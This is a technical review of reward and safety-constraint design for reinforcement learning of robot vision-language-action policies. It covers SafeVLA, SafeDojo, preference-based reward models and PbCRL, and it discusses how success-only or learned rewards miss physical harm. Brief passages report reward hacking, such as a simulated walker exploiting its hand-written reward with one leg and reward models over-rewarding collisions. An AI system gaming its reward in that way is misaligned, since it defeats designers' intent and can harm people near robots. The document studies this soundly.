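A vision-language-action model is a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers usually first train it to imitate recorded demonstrations, and some then improve it with reinforcement learning. The reward in this second stage often includes no physical limit.

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, gave a run 1 point if the simulator registered the task as complete and 0 otherwise. The robot made eight attempts at each task, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. After this training, average success on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks, rose from 91.0 to 99.1 per cent. On 12 two-armed tasks from a harder benchmark, RoboTwin 2.0, it rose from 38.3 to 68.8 per cent. When the policy started from only one demonstration per LIBERO task, success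 rose from 48.9 to 96.9 per cent.

The policy also learned movements that were not in its demonstrations. In one task the robot had to place a can next to a pot, and in every demonstration it grasped, lifted and set down the can. After training, the robot pushed the can across the table instead. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut" and attribute it to the reward, since pushing and grasping earn the same point. Pushing an empty can in a simulator is harmless and may even be the better method. But the robot would get the same point if it spilled a full can or knocked over a glass on the way. The reward can't distinguish these runs, so a success rate of 99 per cent doesn't measure how safely the robot acts.

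Adding a safety gate to this reward would make learning harder at first. If all eight attempts get the same score, none is above average and the policy learns nothing from the group, so Li and colleagues discard such groups. A gate would give some successful attempts a score of zero, and a clumsy policy would produce many more groups in which every attempt scores zero.

Rewards for success can also include a penalty for time taken. *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model whose reward is −1 for every step, 0 on success and a large negative number on failure. The best policy under this reward finishes as quickly as it reliably can. This reward doesn't favor slowing down near a person unless a collision would make the task fail.

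### SafeVLA: counting violations in simulated homes

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added a constraint to this kind of training. Its robot works in simulated homes, where it has to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The homes contain five kinds of hazard: tight corners, obstacles that have moved out of the camera's view, fragile objects standing close together, things balanced near an edge, and dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. The simulator tracks every object exactly, so written rules can detect each violation and add 1 to a total, but they do not measure force. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty for each violation during training.

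The researchers compared this with FLaRe, which uses reinforcement learning to improve task performance only, and with a variant called FLaRe-RS, which subtracts the same safety costs from the reward as a fixed penalty. Each cell gives the success rate and the average cost per run:

| Training | Find an object | Pick up an object | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only (FLaRe) | 82.2%, cost 12.4 | 91.2%, cost 7.1 | 60.5%, cost 43.4 |
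| Fixed penalty (FLaRe-RS) | 75.0%, cost 4.8 | 91.8%, cost 7.5 | 45.0%, cost 18.2 |
| Constraint (SafeVLA) | 86.5%, cost 1.9 | 92.8%, cost 0.4 | 63.7%, cost 8.1 |

Over the three tasks together, SafeVLA's safety cost was 84 per cent lower than FLaRe's, and its success rate was about three percentage points higher. The fixed penalty did not improve safety when the robot was picking things up, and it lowered the success rate on the combined task by 15 points, which shows how hard it is to guess the right penalty. The researchers also tried several fixed penalties within SafeVLA, and none that met the cost limit succeeded as often as the adjustable penalty. This comparison is better evidence than the ContactRL one because only the way of setting the penalty changed.

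The limit is less convincing. The researchers set it at 20 per cent of FLaRe's final cost to avoid choosing an arbitrary number. The permitted cost therefore depends on how unsafe FLaRe's behaviour was, whereas a limit based on pain or injury is at least tied to the harm it is meant to prevent. On the combined task, the limit allows almost nine violations per run, and SafeVLA comes close to that with 8.1.

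The separate cost made a large difference when the robot couldn't succeed. In a test with impossible tasks, FLaRe's average cost rose to 71.7, largely because of repeated collisions, while SafeVLA's was 2.2. FLaRe's training provided no incentive for safe behavior once success was out of reach, and a gate on the score would not have added one.

SafeVLA's results also depended on the hazards in its training. When the researchers trained it in simplified one-room homes without the special hazards, its cost on the finding task rose from 1.9 to 5.0, slightly higher than with the fixed penalty. The constraint also doesn't guarantee the same average cost under new conditions. When the researchers changed the colours in the scenes, the cost on the combined task rose to 15.3, far above the limit.

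Sources disagree about whether to call SafeVLA's safety limit a constraint or a penalty. A survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), describes SafeVLA as training under explicit constraints rather than adding a penalty afterwards. *VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of reinforcement learning typically makes safety a soft objective, and *ShieldVLA* (2026) calls the method a soft penalty on expected cost. Both descriptions are fair, because the method states a constraint but the Lagrange multiplier turns it into a penalty, and nothing in the finished policy blocks an unsafe action.

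ShieldVLA estimates from camera images whether the robot can still avoid an unsafe state. If it can, training maximises the reward, but near danger, training teaches the robot to recover instead. Across five benchmarks, ShieldVLA reduced penalties for unsafe behaviour by an average of 57 per cent compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. However, its safety scores come from a vision-language model that applies a written rubric, so the gain may not come from the training method alone.

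### SafeDojo: predicting contact in imagined video

To avoid violations on a real robot, *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the policy inside a world model, a network that predicts the video that would follow from a proposed movement. Training works like this:

1. The policy proposes its next eight small movements, and the world model generates the corresponding video frames. Repeating this produces a whole imagined run.
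2. One network judges from the frames whether the robot is succeeding. Another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step.
3. The cost of the run is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. An adjustable price pushes the average cost of the runs below 0.2.

Averaging only the 16 worst steps prevents a long stretch of safe movement from offsetting a short dangerous one. The contact network learned from 1,500 simulated runs for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions. The cost therefore starts as a measurement, but the policy trains on a network's estimate of it, just as a reward model estimates human judgments. In tests on new data, the network gave a step with contact a higher risk than a step without contact 91 to 97 per cent of the time.

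The researchers tested the policy on SafeLIBERO, a version of LIBERO with an obstacle near the object. They count a run as a safe success only if the arm completes the task without touching the obstacle, which amounts to using a gate as a test. They also ran each method 50 times on real robot arms, with a box in the way. The "no collision" column averages the paper's results over its 16 simulated tasks:

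| Method | Treatment of safety | Success | Safe success | No collision | Real robots: success | Real robots: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None in the reward | 54.1% | 39.9% | 61.4% | 36% | 14% |
| WoVR | None in the reward | 50.6% | 37.6% | 59.5% | 66% | 22% |
| SafeVLA | Constraint | 54.3% | 45.0% | 71.3% | 40% | 36% |
| SafeDojo | Constraint on predicted contact | 64.5% | 53.3% | 72.8% | 76% | 70% |
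| AEGIS | Filter on each command | 32.4% | 28.5% | 81.5% | 18% | 16% |

WoVR also trains in a world model but rewards only success, and its results show the danger of judging a robot by its success rate. On the real arms, it completed 66 per cent of its runs, more than SafeVLA, but it touched the box in two out of three of those successful runs.

In simulation, SafeDojo beat SafeVLA by 8 points on safe success, but most of the gain came from completing more tasks, and the two policies avoided collisions in almost the same share of runs. The researchers also tested an arrangement that neither policy had trained on, with the obstacles moved away from the target and into the arm's path. In that test, SafeDojo's safe success was 49.62 per cent and SafeVLA's was 49.50, a difference of about one run in 800. SafeDojo's lead was larger on real robots, with 35 safe successes out of 50 against 18,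 although ten trials per task is a small sample.

SafeDojo's penalty weight also adjusted too slowly to correct a poor starting value. On one simulated task, a starting weight of 0.2 led to 58 per cent safe success, compared with 38 per cent for 0.1 and 26 per cent for 0.6. With a step size of 0.05, exceeding the limit by 0.1 raises the weight by only 0.005 per update, and training lasts 20 to 100 updates. The designer therefore still has to find a suitable starting weight by trial and error, which a constraint was supposed to make unnecessary.

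On the same task, the policy met the limit in training, with an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half of what was allowed, but the arm still touched the obstacle in 28 per cent of test runs. The researchers acknowledge that meeting the limit on predicted cost does not show that the policy meets the original constraint in use. Their collision labels record only whether the arm made contact, not how hard, so SafeDojo could not learn a limit in newtons from them.

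## How do human comparisons become a reward?

To train a robot on preference labels, developers first fit a reward model to them. Most later work builds on the recipe of Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*:

1. The policy runs in a simulator and produces trajectories.
2. A program cuts short clips from them and shows a person two at a time. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie, or answers "can't tell", in which case the program discards the pair.
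3. The reward model adjusts its scores to fit the labels collected so far.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to maximise those scores, and the changed policy supplies the next clips.

The steps run at the same time, so the reward model keeps changing while the policy trains on it. The clips last one to two seconds, long enough to show a whole pick-up in the palm task. The researchers asked for comparisons because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores. On the simulated robots, training with a network that learned to predict comparisons also produced better policies than training with one that learned to predict total reward.

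### From a comparison to a score

The reward model gives each step a number $\hat r_t$, and a clip's score is the sum $S=\sum_t \hat r_t$. Fitting it requires a formula that connects scores to choices. The Bradley–Terry model follows from one assumption, that odds multiply. If judges prefer run A to run B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 2 to 1, they should prefer A to C by 6 to 1. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the logarithm of the odds behaves like a distance along a line, and every run can have a position on that line, which is its score:

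$$\ln\frac{P(A\succ B)}{P(B\succ A)}=S_A-S_B$$

Here $P(A\succ B)$ is the probability that a judge prefers A. The two probabilities add up to 1, so

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{S_A}}{e^{S_A}+e^{S_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_A-S_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two gives 0.88. Chess ratings work on the same principle, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who wins.

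Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the judge's choice. In the two pick-ups from the palm task, run B pressed less hard than run A but dragged the screw thread across the skin. Suppose an early reward model has learned little more than "less force is better" and scores B one point higher. It then gives A a 27 per cent chance of winning. The loss is 1.31 if the judge picks A and 0.31 if the judge picks B. The correction to the score gap is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the run the judge rejected, which is 0.73 if the judge picks A. Once the model gives the judge's choice a probability of 99 per cent, another label of the same kind changes almost nothing.

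The label also doesn't show which moment of run B was bad. The correction lowers B's score as a whole, and the network can learn to penalize the scrape specifically only after training on many pairs in which some runs scrape and others don't.

Christiano and colleagues also assumed that judges answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make mistakes even on easy pairs. They trained three reward models instead of one, averaged their predictions, and sent people the pairs on which the predictions differed most. On some tasks, choosing pairs at random worked better.

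The judges were contractors with written instructions, which for some robots came close to a formula. For a one-legged hopping robot, the first priority was movement to the right, and height broke ties. These instructions let the researchers compare the results with training on the simulator's own reward, but the labels partly repeated a rule that a program could have computed. The researchers removed the simulator's penalty for large motor torques because a person watching a video can't see torque. Contact force isn't visible in a video either.

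### How many labels does it take?

Christiano and colleagues used 700 human labels per task to nearly match the results of training on the true reward in eight simulated control tasks. Contractors needed three to five seconds to compare each pair. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 labels each. The method could also teach behaviour for which nobody had written a reward. For example, teaching a backflip took 900 labels and less than an hour of a person's time.

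People have to keep labelling clips as the policy changes, whereas a designer writes a force limit once. If people label only clips from the start of training, the reward model is not trained on the later behaviour it has to score. In the game Pong, some policies trained this way learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely.

*PEBBLE*, by Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), reduced the number of labels needed with two changes. The robot first explores without labels, earning reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so the first clips are more useful than clips of random twitching. Whenever the reward model changes, the program also rescores all stored experience, so the policy can keep learning from old runs. With 1,400 labels, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in three simulated walking and running tasks. Those labels came from a program that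 always picked the clip with the higher true reward.

The researchers also acted as judges. They used 50 labels to teach the backflip and 200 to teach a four-legged robot to wave a front leg. Another 200 labels corrected a case of reward hacking, in which the benchmark's hand-written reward gave its maximum score to a simulated walker that used only one leg. With the human labels, the walker learned to use both legs.

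Learning to touch and move objects takes many more labels than learning to walk. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, also trained the reward model to predict what happens next, which needs no labels. On a walking task, their method with 50 labels reached 66 per cent of the return from training on the true reward, averaged over training, while PEBBLE with 500 labels reached 74 per cent. But on a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, PEBBLE reached only 28 per cent with 10,000 labels, and the best method in the comparison reached 48 per cent. At four seconds each, 10,000 labels would take a person about 11 hours. These labels again came from an error-free simulated judge. For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues found that real people's labels were between half as efficient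 and just as efficient as simulated ones, except on one robot, where people's labels worked better.

### Does a label express a total or a regret?

The formula so far assumes that a judge adds up the rewards in each clip and tends to prefer the larger sum. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, set this account beside another, in which the judge asks how well the robot did given the situation it was in. On that account, the score of a clip is

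$$S=\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t),\qquad A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

$V^*(s)$ is the most reward the robot could still collect from situation $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the most it could still collect after taking action $a$. The difference $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is zero for the best action and negative for any other, so the score measures regret, the reward lost by not taking the best action.

The two accounts can disagree about safety. Suppose the reward is minus the force on the hand, and a judge sees these clips:

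| | Force at three moments | Sum of rewards | Best possible sum from the same start | Reward thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip 1: backs off as fast as it can | 60, 40, 20 N | −120 | −120 | 0 |
| Clip 2: presses harder and harder | 5, 15, 30 N | −50 | −5 | 45 |

A judge who adds up force prefers clip 2, while one who judges by regret prefers clip 1, because its robot did everything right after a bad start. Instructions can push judges toward either method. Christiano and colleagues told judges of Atari clips to ignore how the game had reached its current state, which favors judging by regret. For a reaching arm, they asked judges to consider how close the arm stayed to its target throughout the clip, which is more like adding up a score.

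The difference may not matter much if the policy only has to maximise reward. Lin and Brown cite earlier results showing that if judges compare clips by regret and the designer fits a sum anyway, maximising the learned score still leads to the same best policy. But the score then measures avoidable mistakes, whereas a safety limit is meant to restrict harm. Clip 1 begins with 60 newtons on someone's palm but has no regret, so a cap on total regret would permit it.

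Some methods built on the regret account skip the reward model. Contrastive preference learning puts the policy's own action probabilities where the score used to be:

$$S=\alpha\sum_t \gamma^t \ln \pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the scale and $\gamma$ gives later steps less weight. Fitting the labels makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the other. This avoids the difficulties of reinforcement learning, but it leaves no separate reward for an engineer to inspect or cap.

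### What the labels leave open

The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores, so it predicts the same preferences for three runs scored 3, 1 and −2 as for three runs scored 103, 101 and 98. Because the labels don't determine where zero lies, Christiano and colleagues shift the learned rewards to an average of zero. They also rescale the rewards to a fixed spread.

For safety, this means that comparisons alone contain no line between safe and unsafe. If every run in a batch bruises the hand, the judge still picks the better run of each pair, and the least bad one gets the top score. A batch of harmless runs could produce identical labels. A constraint needs a threshold, so the designer has to ask a second question: was this run safe? The yes-or-no answers can train a cost $C$ through

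$$P(\text{unsafe})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-C}}$$

Adding a constant to $C$ now changes the predictions, so its zero is fixed at the point where judges are evenly split. Lin and Brown note that Safe RLHF, which learns both a reward and a constraint from people's judgements, uses a different type of label for each. Comparing every run with a reference run that everyone considers just tolerable would also work, but it amounts to asking the same yes-or-no question.

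A constant can also matter when there is no constraint. Adding one point to every step doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length, but whole runs differ in length. In the palm task, a run ends when the gripper takes the screw, or after 150 steps. A robot that never takes the screw therefore collects 150 extra points, while one that takes it after 20 steps collects only 20, which gives the robot a reason to delay. Subtracting a point per step would give it a reason to rush. Christiano and colleagues removed early endings from their tasks because when a run ends can reveal information about the goal. Metcalf and colleagues mention the opposite problem, that if the true reward is a fixed penalty for each step, clips of equal length always tie and the labels contain no information about the penalty.

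The scale of the scores is also not fixed. Lin and Brown's version of the formula multiplies each score by a factor that represents how consistently the judge chooses. Doubling all the scores and halving that factor gives the same probabilities, so "10 points" doesn't correspond to any particular amount of harm. A designer who adds a learned reward to another reward has to choose its weight, and Lin and Brown found the results very sensitive to that weight.

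The formula also flattens out when the gap between scores is large, so preference labels barely distinguish a harmful outcome from a much worse one. Suppose a clean pick-up scores 0, one that bruises the hand scores −5, and one that breaks a finger scores −10. Judges then prefer the clean run to the bruise with a probability of 0.993, and to the broken finger with a probability of 0.99995. If people compare clean runs with bruising runs 100 times, there is about an even chance that all 100 labels will favour the clean run, which is also the likely result of 100 comparisons with a broken finger. If judges also answer at random 10 per cent of the time, the two probabilities become 0.944 and 0.950.

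Comparing the bruise directly with the broken finger shows which is worse but barely shows how much worse, which training depends on. If one run in a hundred breaks a finger, a score of −10 for that injury lowers the policy's average score by 0.1 points per run. Any habit that causes this risk but gains more than 0.1 points, such as a slightly faster approach, is then worth it to the policy. If the designer considers a broken finger a thousand points worse than a clean run, the same habit should have to gain more than 10 points. Adding comparisons among many injuries of intermediate severity could let the scores cover a wider range, because small gaps are easier to measure, but this would require recordings of all those injuries.

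Lin and Brown prove that comparisons can at least put every safe run above every unsafe one, under a strong condition. Suppose a run has $L$ steps, each step is worth between $-R$ and $R$ points to any judge, and an unsafe step costs $K$ points. The best possible unsafe run scores $LR-K$ and the worst possible safe run scores $-LR$, so the safe run always wins if

$$K>2LR$$

For runs of 150 steps worth at most one point each, $K$ must exceed 300. All judges then agree on which run is better whenever one is safe and the other is unsafe, and a reward model fitted to unlimited labels ranks such pairs the same way. This condition rules out any judge who would accept a slight violation for a much better result. The ranking also doesn't show where the unsafe runs begin.

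In a test on two simulated tasks, Lin and Brown used ten times as many labels from one group of judges as from the others. The reward model still scored safe runs above unsafe ones, but it overrated runs that suited that group's goal.

### Reward models that score any robot video

Collecting hundreds or thousands of labels per task is impractical for a robot that should follow any instruction. Researchers have therefore built general-purpose reward models, which take a video of a robot and a written instruction and output a score. Most are trained on task progress instead of human comparisons. In a video of a successful demonstration, the first frame is labeled roughly 0, the middle frame 0.5 and the last frame 1, regardless of what the robot is doing in the middle frame.

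Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, compared their own model with several others, including RoboReward, by Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026). The last column shows how well each model ranked failed, mediocre and successful runs of the same task, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is no better than chance and −1 is a reversed one:

| Model | Where its scores come from | Human scores or comparisons | Ranking |
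|---|---|---|---|
| GVL | An existing vision-language model estimates task completion from shuffled frames | None added | 0.19 |
| ReWiND | Progress in successful demonstrations, with rewound videos as failures | None | 0.01 |
| Robo-Dopamine | Progress between frames of forward and rewound videos | None | 0.45 |
| RoboReward (smaller version) | Progress from 1 to 5, with failures made from successful videos | Scores from RoboArena | 0.50 |
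| Robometer | Progress, plus automatically generated comparisons | Scores from RoboArena | 0.64 |

The test used 976 videos from three institutions, none of them in any model's training data. The test somewhat favours Robometer, because Robometer's developers designed it and ran Robo-Dopamine without the goal image that model normally takes as input.

None of the five learns mainly from people comparing runs. Wan and colleagues' survey lists Robometer under human preference, but Robometer's developers generate the comparisons without asking people to judge them. They rank a successful run above a failed run of the same task, a video that matches the instruction above a video of another task, and a clip played forwards above the same clip with part of it rewound, which imitates a robot undoing its work. These labels are easy to produce and mostly correct about the task, but they contain no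 judgement about safety.

RoboReward creates examples of failure by changing the instruction or cutting the video short. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to "clean the pot on the stove". Under the scoring rubric, a run earns the full 5 points if its final state meets every requirement, so a collision along the way need not lower the score.

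As rewards for completing tasks, these models work fairly well. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained a real robot arm on two tasks, with a person or a model scoring the end of each run, and then tested each policy 20 times:

| Source of the reward | Move a toy onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward (larger version) | 50% | 80% |
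| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was Google's 2025 model for reasoning about robots, so newer general models may do better. The person's scores, just 1 for success and 0 for failure, still worked better than five-point scores from either model.

In a similar experiment, Liang and colleagues used Robometer to raise a robot's success rate from 20 to 85 per cent. The rate was 55 per cent with RoboReward, which often gave the highest score when the robot moved the wrong object. They report that the robot also learned to avoid some of the collisions it had made before. The reward doesn't specifically penalize collisions, so the robot probably learned to avoid them because they made the task fail.

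Both teams also tested how much failed runs contribute to training. Robometer's ranking score was 0.31 when it learned from progress alone, 0.54 with the automatic comparisons, and 0.64 with real failed runs added. If no runs tie, these scores mean it ordered 66, 77 and 82 per cent of pairs correctly. For RoboReward, leaving out the manufactured failures raised the average error on the whole test from 0.85 to 1.45 points on the five-point scale. But the manufactured failures did not reduce the error on real runs from RoboArena, which was 0.81 with them and 0.80 without. Both versions had trained on real failures from RoboArena.

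### When people and reward models disagree

In RoboArena, evaluators at several sites test robot policies on real arms. Each evaluator thinks of a task, such as wiping a whiteboard, and runs several policies from similar starting positions without knowing which is which. They score each run from 0 to 100, say which of two runs was better, and write down why. The reasons can include an unstable grasp or an unsafe contact, so these judgements cover more than whether the robot finished the task.

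In *Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) used these records to test three reward models: ReWiND, Robo-Dopamine, and GVL running on GPT-5. They took 723 tasks with two to six runs each and ranked the runs by the evaluators' scores. They then added up each model's rewards over a run and calculated the fraction of pairs of runs that the model put in the same order as the evaluator, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

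The three models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs for the 427 tasks that involved picking up and placing objects. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects to a new position and for pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for tool use. There were only 47 tool-use tasks, and if each supplied one pair, chance alone would move the result by about 7 percentage points either way. The drop from pick-and-place to tool use is probably real, but the differences between models on tool use may not be.

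The researchers conclude that the models systematically over-reward bad behaviour. The evidence comes from individual videos, since agreement on rankings alone can't show over-rewarding. A model that gave every run 50 extra points would still rank them in the same order. In one video, which the researchers recorded on their own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, and all three models kept raising the reward. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and some landed beside the plate, but GVL and ReWiND still gave rising rewards. Both results are what one would expect from models that learned to track progress, since the lid did get closer to the table and the cup did empty.

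Tian and colleagues blame the training data. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because developers filter out failures before training a policy to imitate them. To test whether failures would help, the researchers added examples to GVL's prompt, which requires no retraining:

- **Written descriptions of typical failures**, summarised from the evaluators' comments, made almost no difference.
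- **Descriptions with video frames of real failures** improved agreement by about 8 per cent on simple tasks such as picking and pushing, where failures are easy to see. They didn't help with tool use.
- **Descriptions, frames and a reward for every moment of the failed run** improved agreement by about 10 per cent on pouring and tool use.

RoboArena has no moment-by-moment rewards, so the researchers had GVL score each pair of runs ten times and kept a set of rewards that agreed with the evaluator's preference. They then used the worse run's rewards as the example. In one test, GVL with this example sharply lowered its score when a robot dropped a wiper, but it had not done so with the other prompts.

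This evidence is encouraging but limited. The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the gain may be smaller on tasks where nobody has yet seen a failure. The researchers changed only GVL's prompt and did not train a robot on the improved scores. Wan and colleagues found no robotics study that had measured how much a policy can be trained on a learned score before the score stops reflecting how well the policy does the task.

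Tian and colleagues discuss the objection that designers should write checkable rules, for instance in signal temporal logic, instead of learning rewards. A rule against contact between the lid and the bowl would have caught the collision, if a simulator or sensor could detect it. Tian and colleagues answer that such rules have been hard to extend to the variety of the open world, though the two kinds of reward may complement each other.

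Another objection is that cameras miss important information, such as force, sound and touch. One reply is that the human evaluators judged these runs accurately without force or touch readings either. That is a good answer for spilled nuts and a struck bowl, but not for a gripper that presses too hard on a palm, because 40 and 140 newtons can look much the same on video.

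## What happens when the same limit is taught by measurement and by comparison?

A robot trained on people's labels may press too hard because the judges missed something on the video. Comparisons might lose information even when the judge misses nothing, and *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* comes closest to testing this. Its judge is a program that reads the exact safety cost from a simulator and labels runs accordingly. The true-cost baseline policy trains on the exact cost, while the other policies train on costs that a network has learned from labels. All of them use the same kind of constrained learning, with an adjustable penalty for violations.

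The tasks come from Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robots and hazards. In the Goal task, a small robot drives to one target after another, and every collision with an obstacle adds 1 to the run's cost. In the Button task, it has to press the correct button while some of the obstacles move. Each run lasts 1,000 steps, and the average cost per run may be at most 20 for Goal and 40 for Button. Walker2d is a two-legged robot that earns reward for speed. Every step above a speed limit adds 1 to its cost, and the average cost per run may be at most 5.

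For each pair of runs, the program recorded which had the lower cost. Because comparisons alone can't set a limit, it also gave a safety verdict on whether each run was within the limit. Every method had a budget of 20,000 queries. In the table, RLSF is an earlier method that learns from safety verdicts only, and PbCRL is the researchers' own. Each cell gives the true cost per run, followed by the return, which is the total task reward:

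| Source of the cost | Goal (limit 20) | Button (limit 40) | Walker2d (limit 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's true cost | 20.70, return 23.5 | 38.25, return 9.0 | 4.88, return 3,057 |
| Standard Bradley–Terry model | 26.97, return 24.3 | 50.78, return 9.0 | 4.91, return 2,807 |
| RLSF | 8.20, return 5.8 | 4.26, return −2.0 | 3.66, return 2,415 |
| PbCRL | 18.50, return 23.4 | 37.51, return 8.7 | 4.62, return 2,659 |

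With the standard Bradley–Terry model, the robot exceeded its limit by 35 per cent on Goal and 27 per cent on Button. Yet it roughly met the limit on the learned cost it was trained with. That limit is zero, and the policy's average was 0.12 on Goal and −0.51 on Button. On Button, the network classified 82 per cent of runs correctly, compared with 80 per cent for PbCRL, which stayed within the limit. A designer who checks a learned cost only by its accuracy on labels could therefore choose the less safe of the two.

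The true-cost baseline slightly exceeded the limit on Goal and on two of the study's other tasks. It reached 36.17 against a limit of 35 on Push (moving a box past obstacles) and 5.03 against 5 on Humanoid. The price method tends to settle near the limit, so it can end up 3 or 4 per cent over even with exact measurements.

The standard model stayed within its limit on only one of the six tasks, Walker2d. On the other two robots with a speed limit, it exceeded the limit by less than the variation between training runs, so most of the evidence against it comes from the three obstacle tasks. When the researchers set the limit to 20 for every task, the standard model exceeded it on all six, though by only 0.43 on Walker2d.

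### Correct rankings with the wrong average

Suppose the robot makes ten runs in the Goal task. Nine have no collisions, and in the tenth the robot gets stuck among the obstacles and collides 300 times. The average cost is 30, which is over the limit of 20. Suppose a network assigns a cost of 0 to each clean run and 40 to the bad one. It ranks every pair correctly and puts only the bad run above the limit. But its average cost is 4, which is under the limit, so the penalty on collisions falls and the policy takes more risks.

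More labels of the same kind would hardly help, because the Bradley–Terry formula flattens out when the gap between two scores is large, and a run with 300 collisions gets the same "unsafe" label as one with 45.

The researchers argue that safety costs are often heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large values account for much of the average. One violation tends to lead to others, since a robot that has just hit an obstacle is probably still close to it. They found that the standard model produces a more symmetric spread of costs, without the long tail. In a sample of 5,000 Goal runs, the true average cost was above the limit, but the average of the standard model's learned costs was below it.

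They also measured how far each set of learned costs was from the true costs, using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much the values in one distribution would have to shift to match the other. On Goal, the distance was 42.7 for the standard model and 16.8 for PbCRL. In all three obstacle tasks, a smaller distance went with a true cost closer to the limit.

A simulated driving task with a blocked road fits this explanation less well. The distances were almost equal, at 6.0 and 5.9, yet the standard model broke the limit and PbCRL did not. The missing tail probably causes much of the problem in the obstacle tasks, but something else may contribute.

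The problem also depends on how the designer states the limit. If the rule were "at most one run in twenty may have more than 20 collisions", the learned costs in the example would give the right answer, because one run in ten is over the limit on either scale. Safety verdicts contain exactly the information needed to apply such a rule. The study didn't test this kind of limit, which has the drawback of treating 21 collisions and 300 as equally bad.

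### The dead zone

PbCRL corrects the underestimate by asking more of unsafe runs. The standard model trains the network to give them a cost above zero. PbCRL trains it to give them a cost above some positive number $\delta$, while safe runs should still come out below zero. The gap between 0 and $\delta$, where no run is supposed to end up, is the dead zone. For an unsafe run with learned cost $\hat C$, the loss becomes

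$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\hat C-\delta)}}$$

and the upward push on $\hat C$ is $1/(1+e^{\hat C-\delta})$. If the run already has a learned cost of 2, the push is 0.12 in the standard model, where $\delta$ is zero, and 0.27 when $\delta$ is 1. Unsafe runs therefore end up with higher costs, and the average rises.

The gain depends heavily on the size of the dead zone:

| $\delta$ | Goal: true cost (limit 20) | Goal: return | Push: true cost (limit 35) | Push: return |
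|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.05 | 24.55 | 42.50 | 4.15 |
| 0.1 | 27.46 | 24.79 | 40.26 | 3.81 |
| 1 | 18.50 | 23.41 | 34.86 | 3.20 |
| 2 | 16.49 | 22.51 | 30.91 | 2.96 |

A dead zone of 0.1 was too small to bring either task within its limit, while 2 made the robot more cautious than necessary. At 1, the robot got under the limit on Goal with about 5 per cent less return. The loss was larger on Push, where PbCRL's return was a third below the true-cost baseline's 4.77, although that baseline slightly exceeded the limit.

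The dead zone wasn't enough by itself to keep the cost under the limit. PbCRL collects 18,000 of its labels before the policy starts training and the other 2,000 on runs the policy produces as it learns. Without those later labels, the true cost was 22.70 on Goal and 37.48 on Push, both over the limit. PbCRL also has a term that spreads the learned costs apart, which made learning faster and raised the final return on Goal, but removing it barely changed the final cost.

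A designer who has only labels would find it hard to choose $\delta$. In the example of ten runs, the average exceeds 20 only if the bad run's learned cost is above 200, and the designer can't work out that number from the labels. PbCRL adjusts $\delta$ during training by comparing the predicted share of unsafe runs with the share in the labels. But that share is one in ten whether the bad run has 40 collisions or 300.

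The researchers prove that the dead zone gives every unsafe run a higher learned cost than the standard model would after the same amount of training. They describe this as recovering the heavy tail. However, adding the same constant to the cost of every unsafe run would also satisfy the result they prove, so the proof shows that the correction goes in the right direction, but only the experiments show that its size was about right.

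A simpler remedy is to keep the standard model and give it a stricter limit. The researchers tried limits of 18, 15 and 10 on Goal. These lowered the true cost but gave a worse trade-off between cost and return than PbCRL did. Choosing the stricter limit also requires some knowledge of the true cost.

### A judge that never makes a mistake

The program computed its labels from the true cost, so the difference between 20.70 and 26.97 on Goal comes from the labels' format and how the network learned from them, not from human error. The researchers list their assumption of noise-free feedback as a limitation.

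People could hardly have given these labels. To apply the limit on Goal, a judge would have to watch 1,000 steps, count the collisions, and label a run with 20 collisions safe but one with 21 unsafe. People would have to do this for 20,000 queries. The first 18,000 queries also used runs by an agent trained on the true cost. Such an agent wouldn't exist in the situation the method is meant for, where nobody has written the cost down.

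The researchers did test the effect of wrong labels by corrupting a share of the preference labels. On Goal, PbCRL's distance from the true costs rose from 16.8 to 36.8 with 10 per cent noise, not far below the standard model's 42.7 with clean labels. At 30 per cent noise, PbCRL was slightly worse than the standard model (82.8 against 79.6). The researchers report only these distances, so it is unclear how often a robot trained on the noisy labels would collide.

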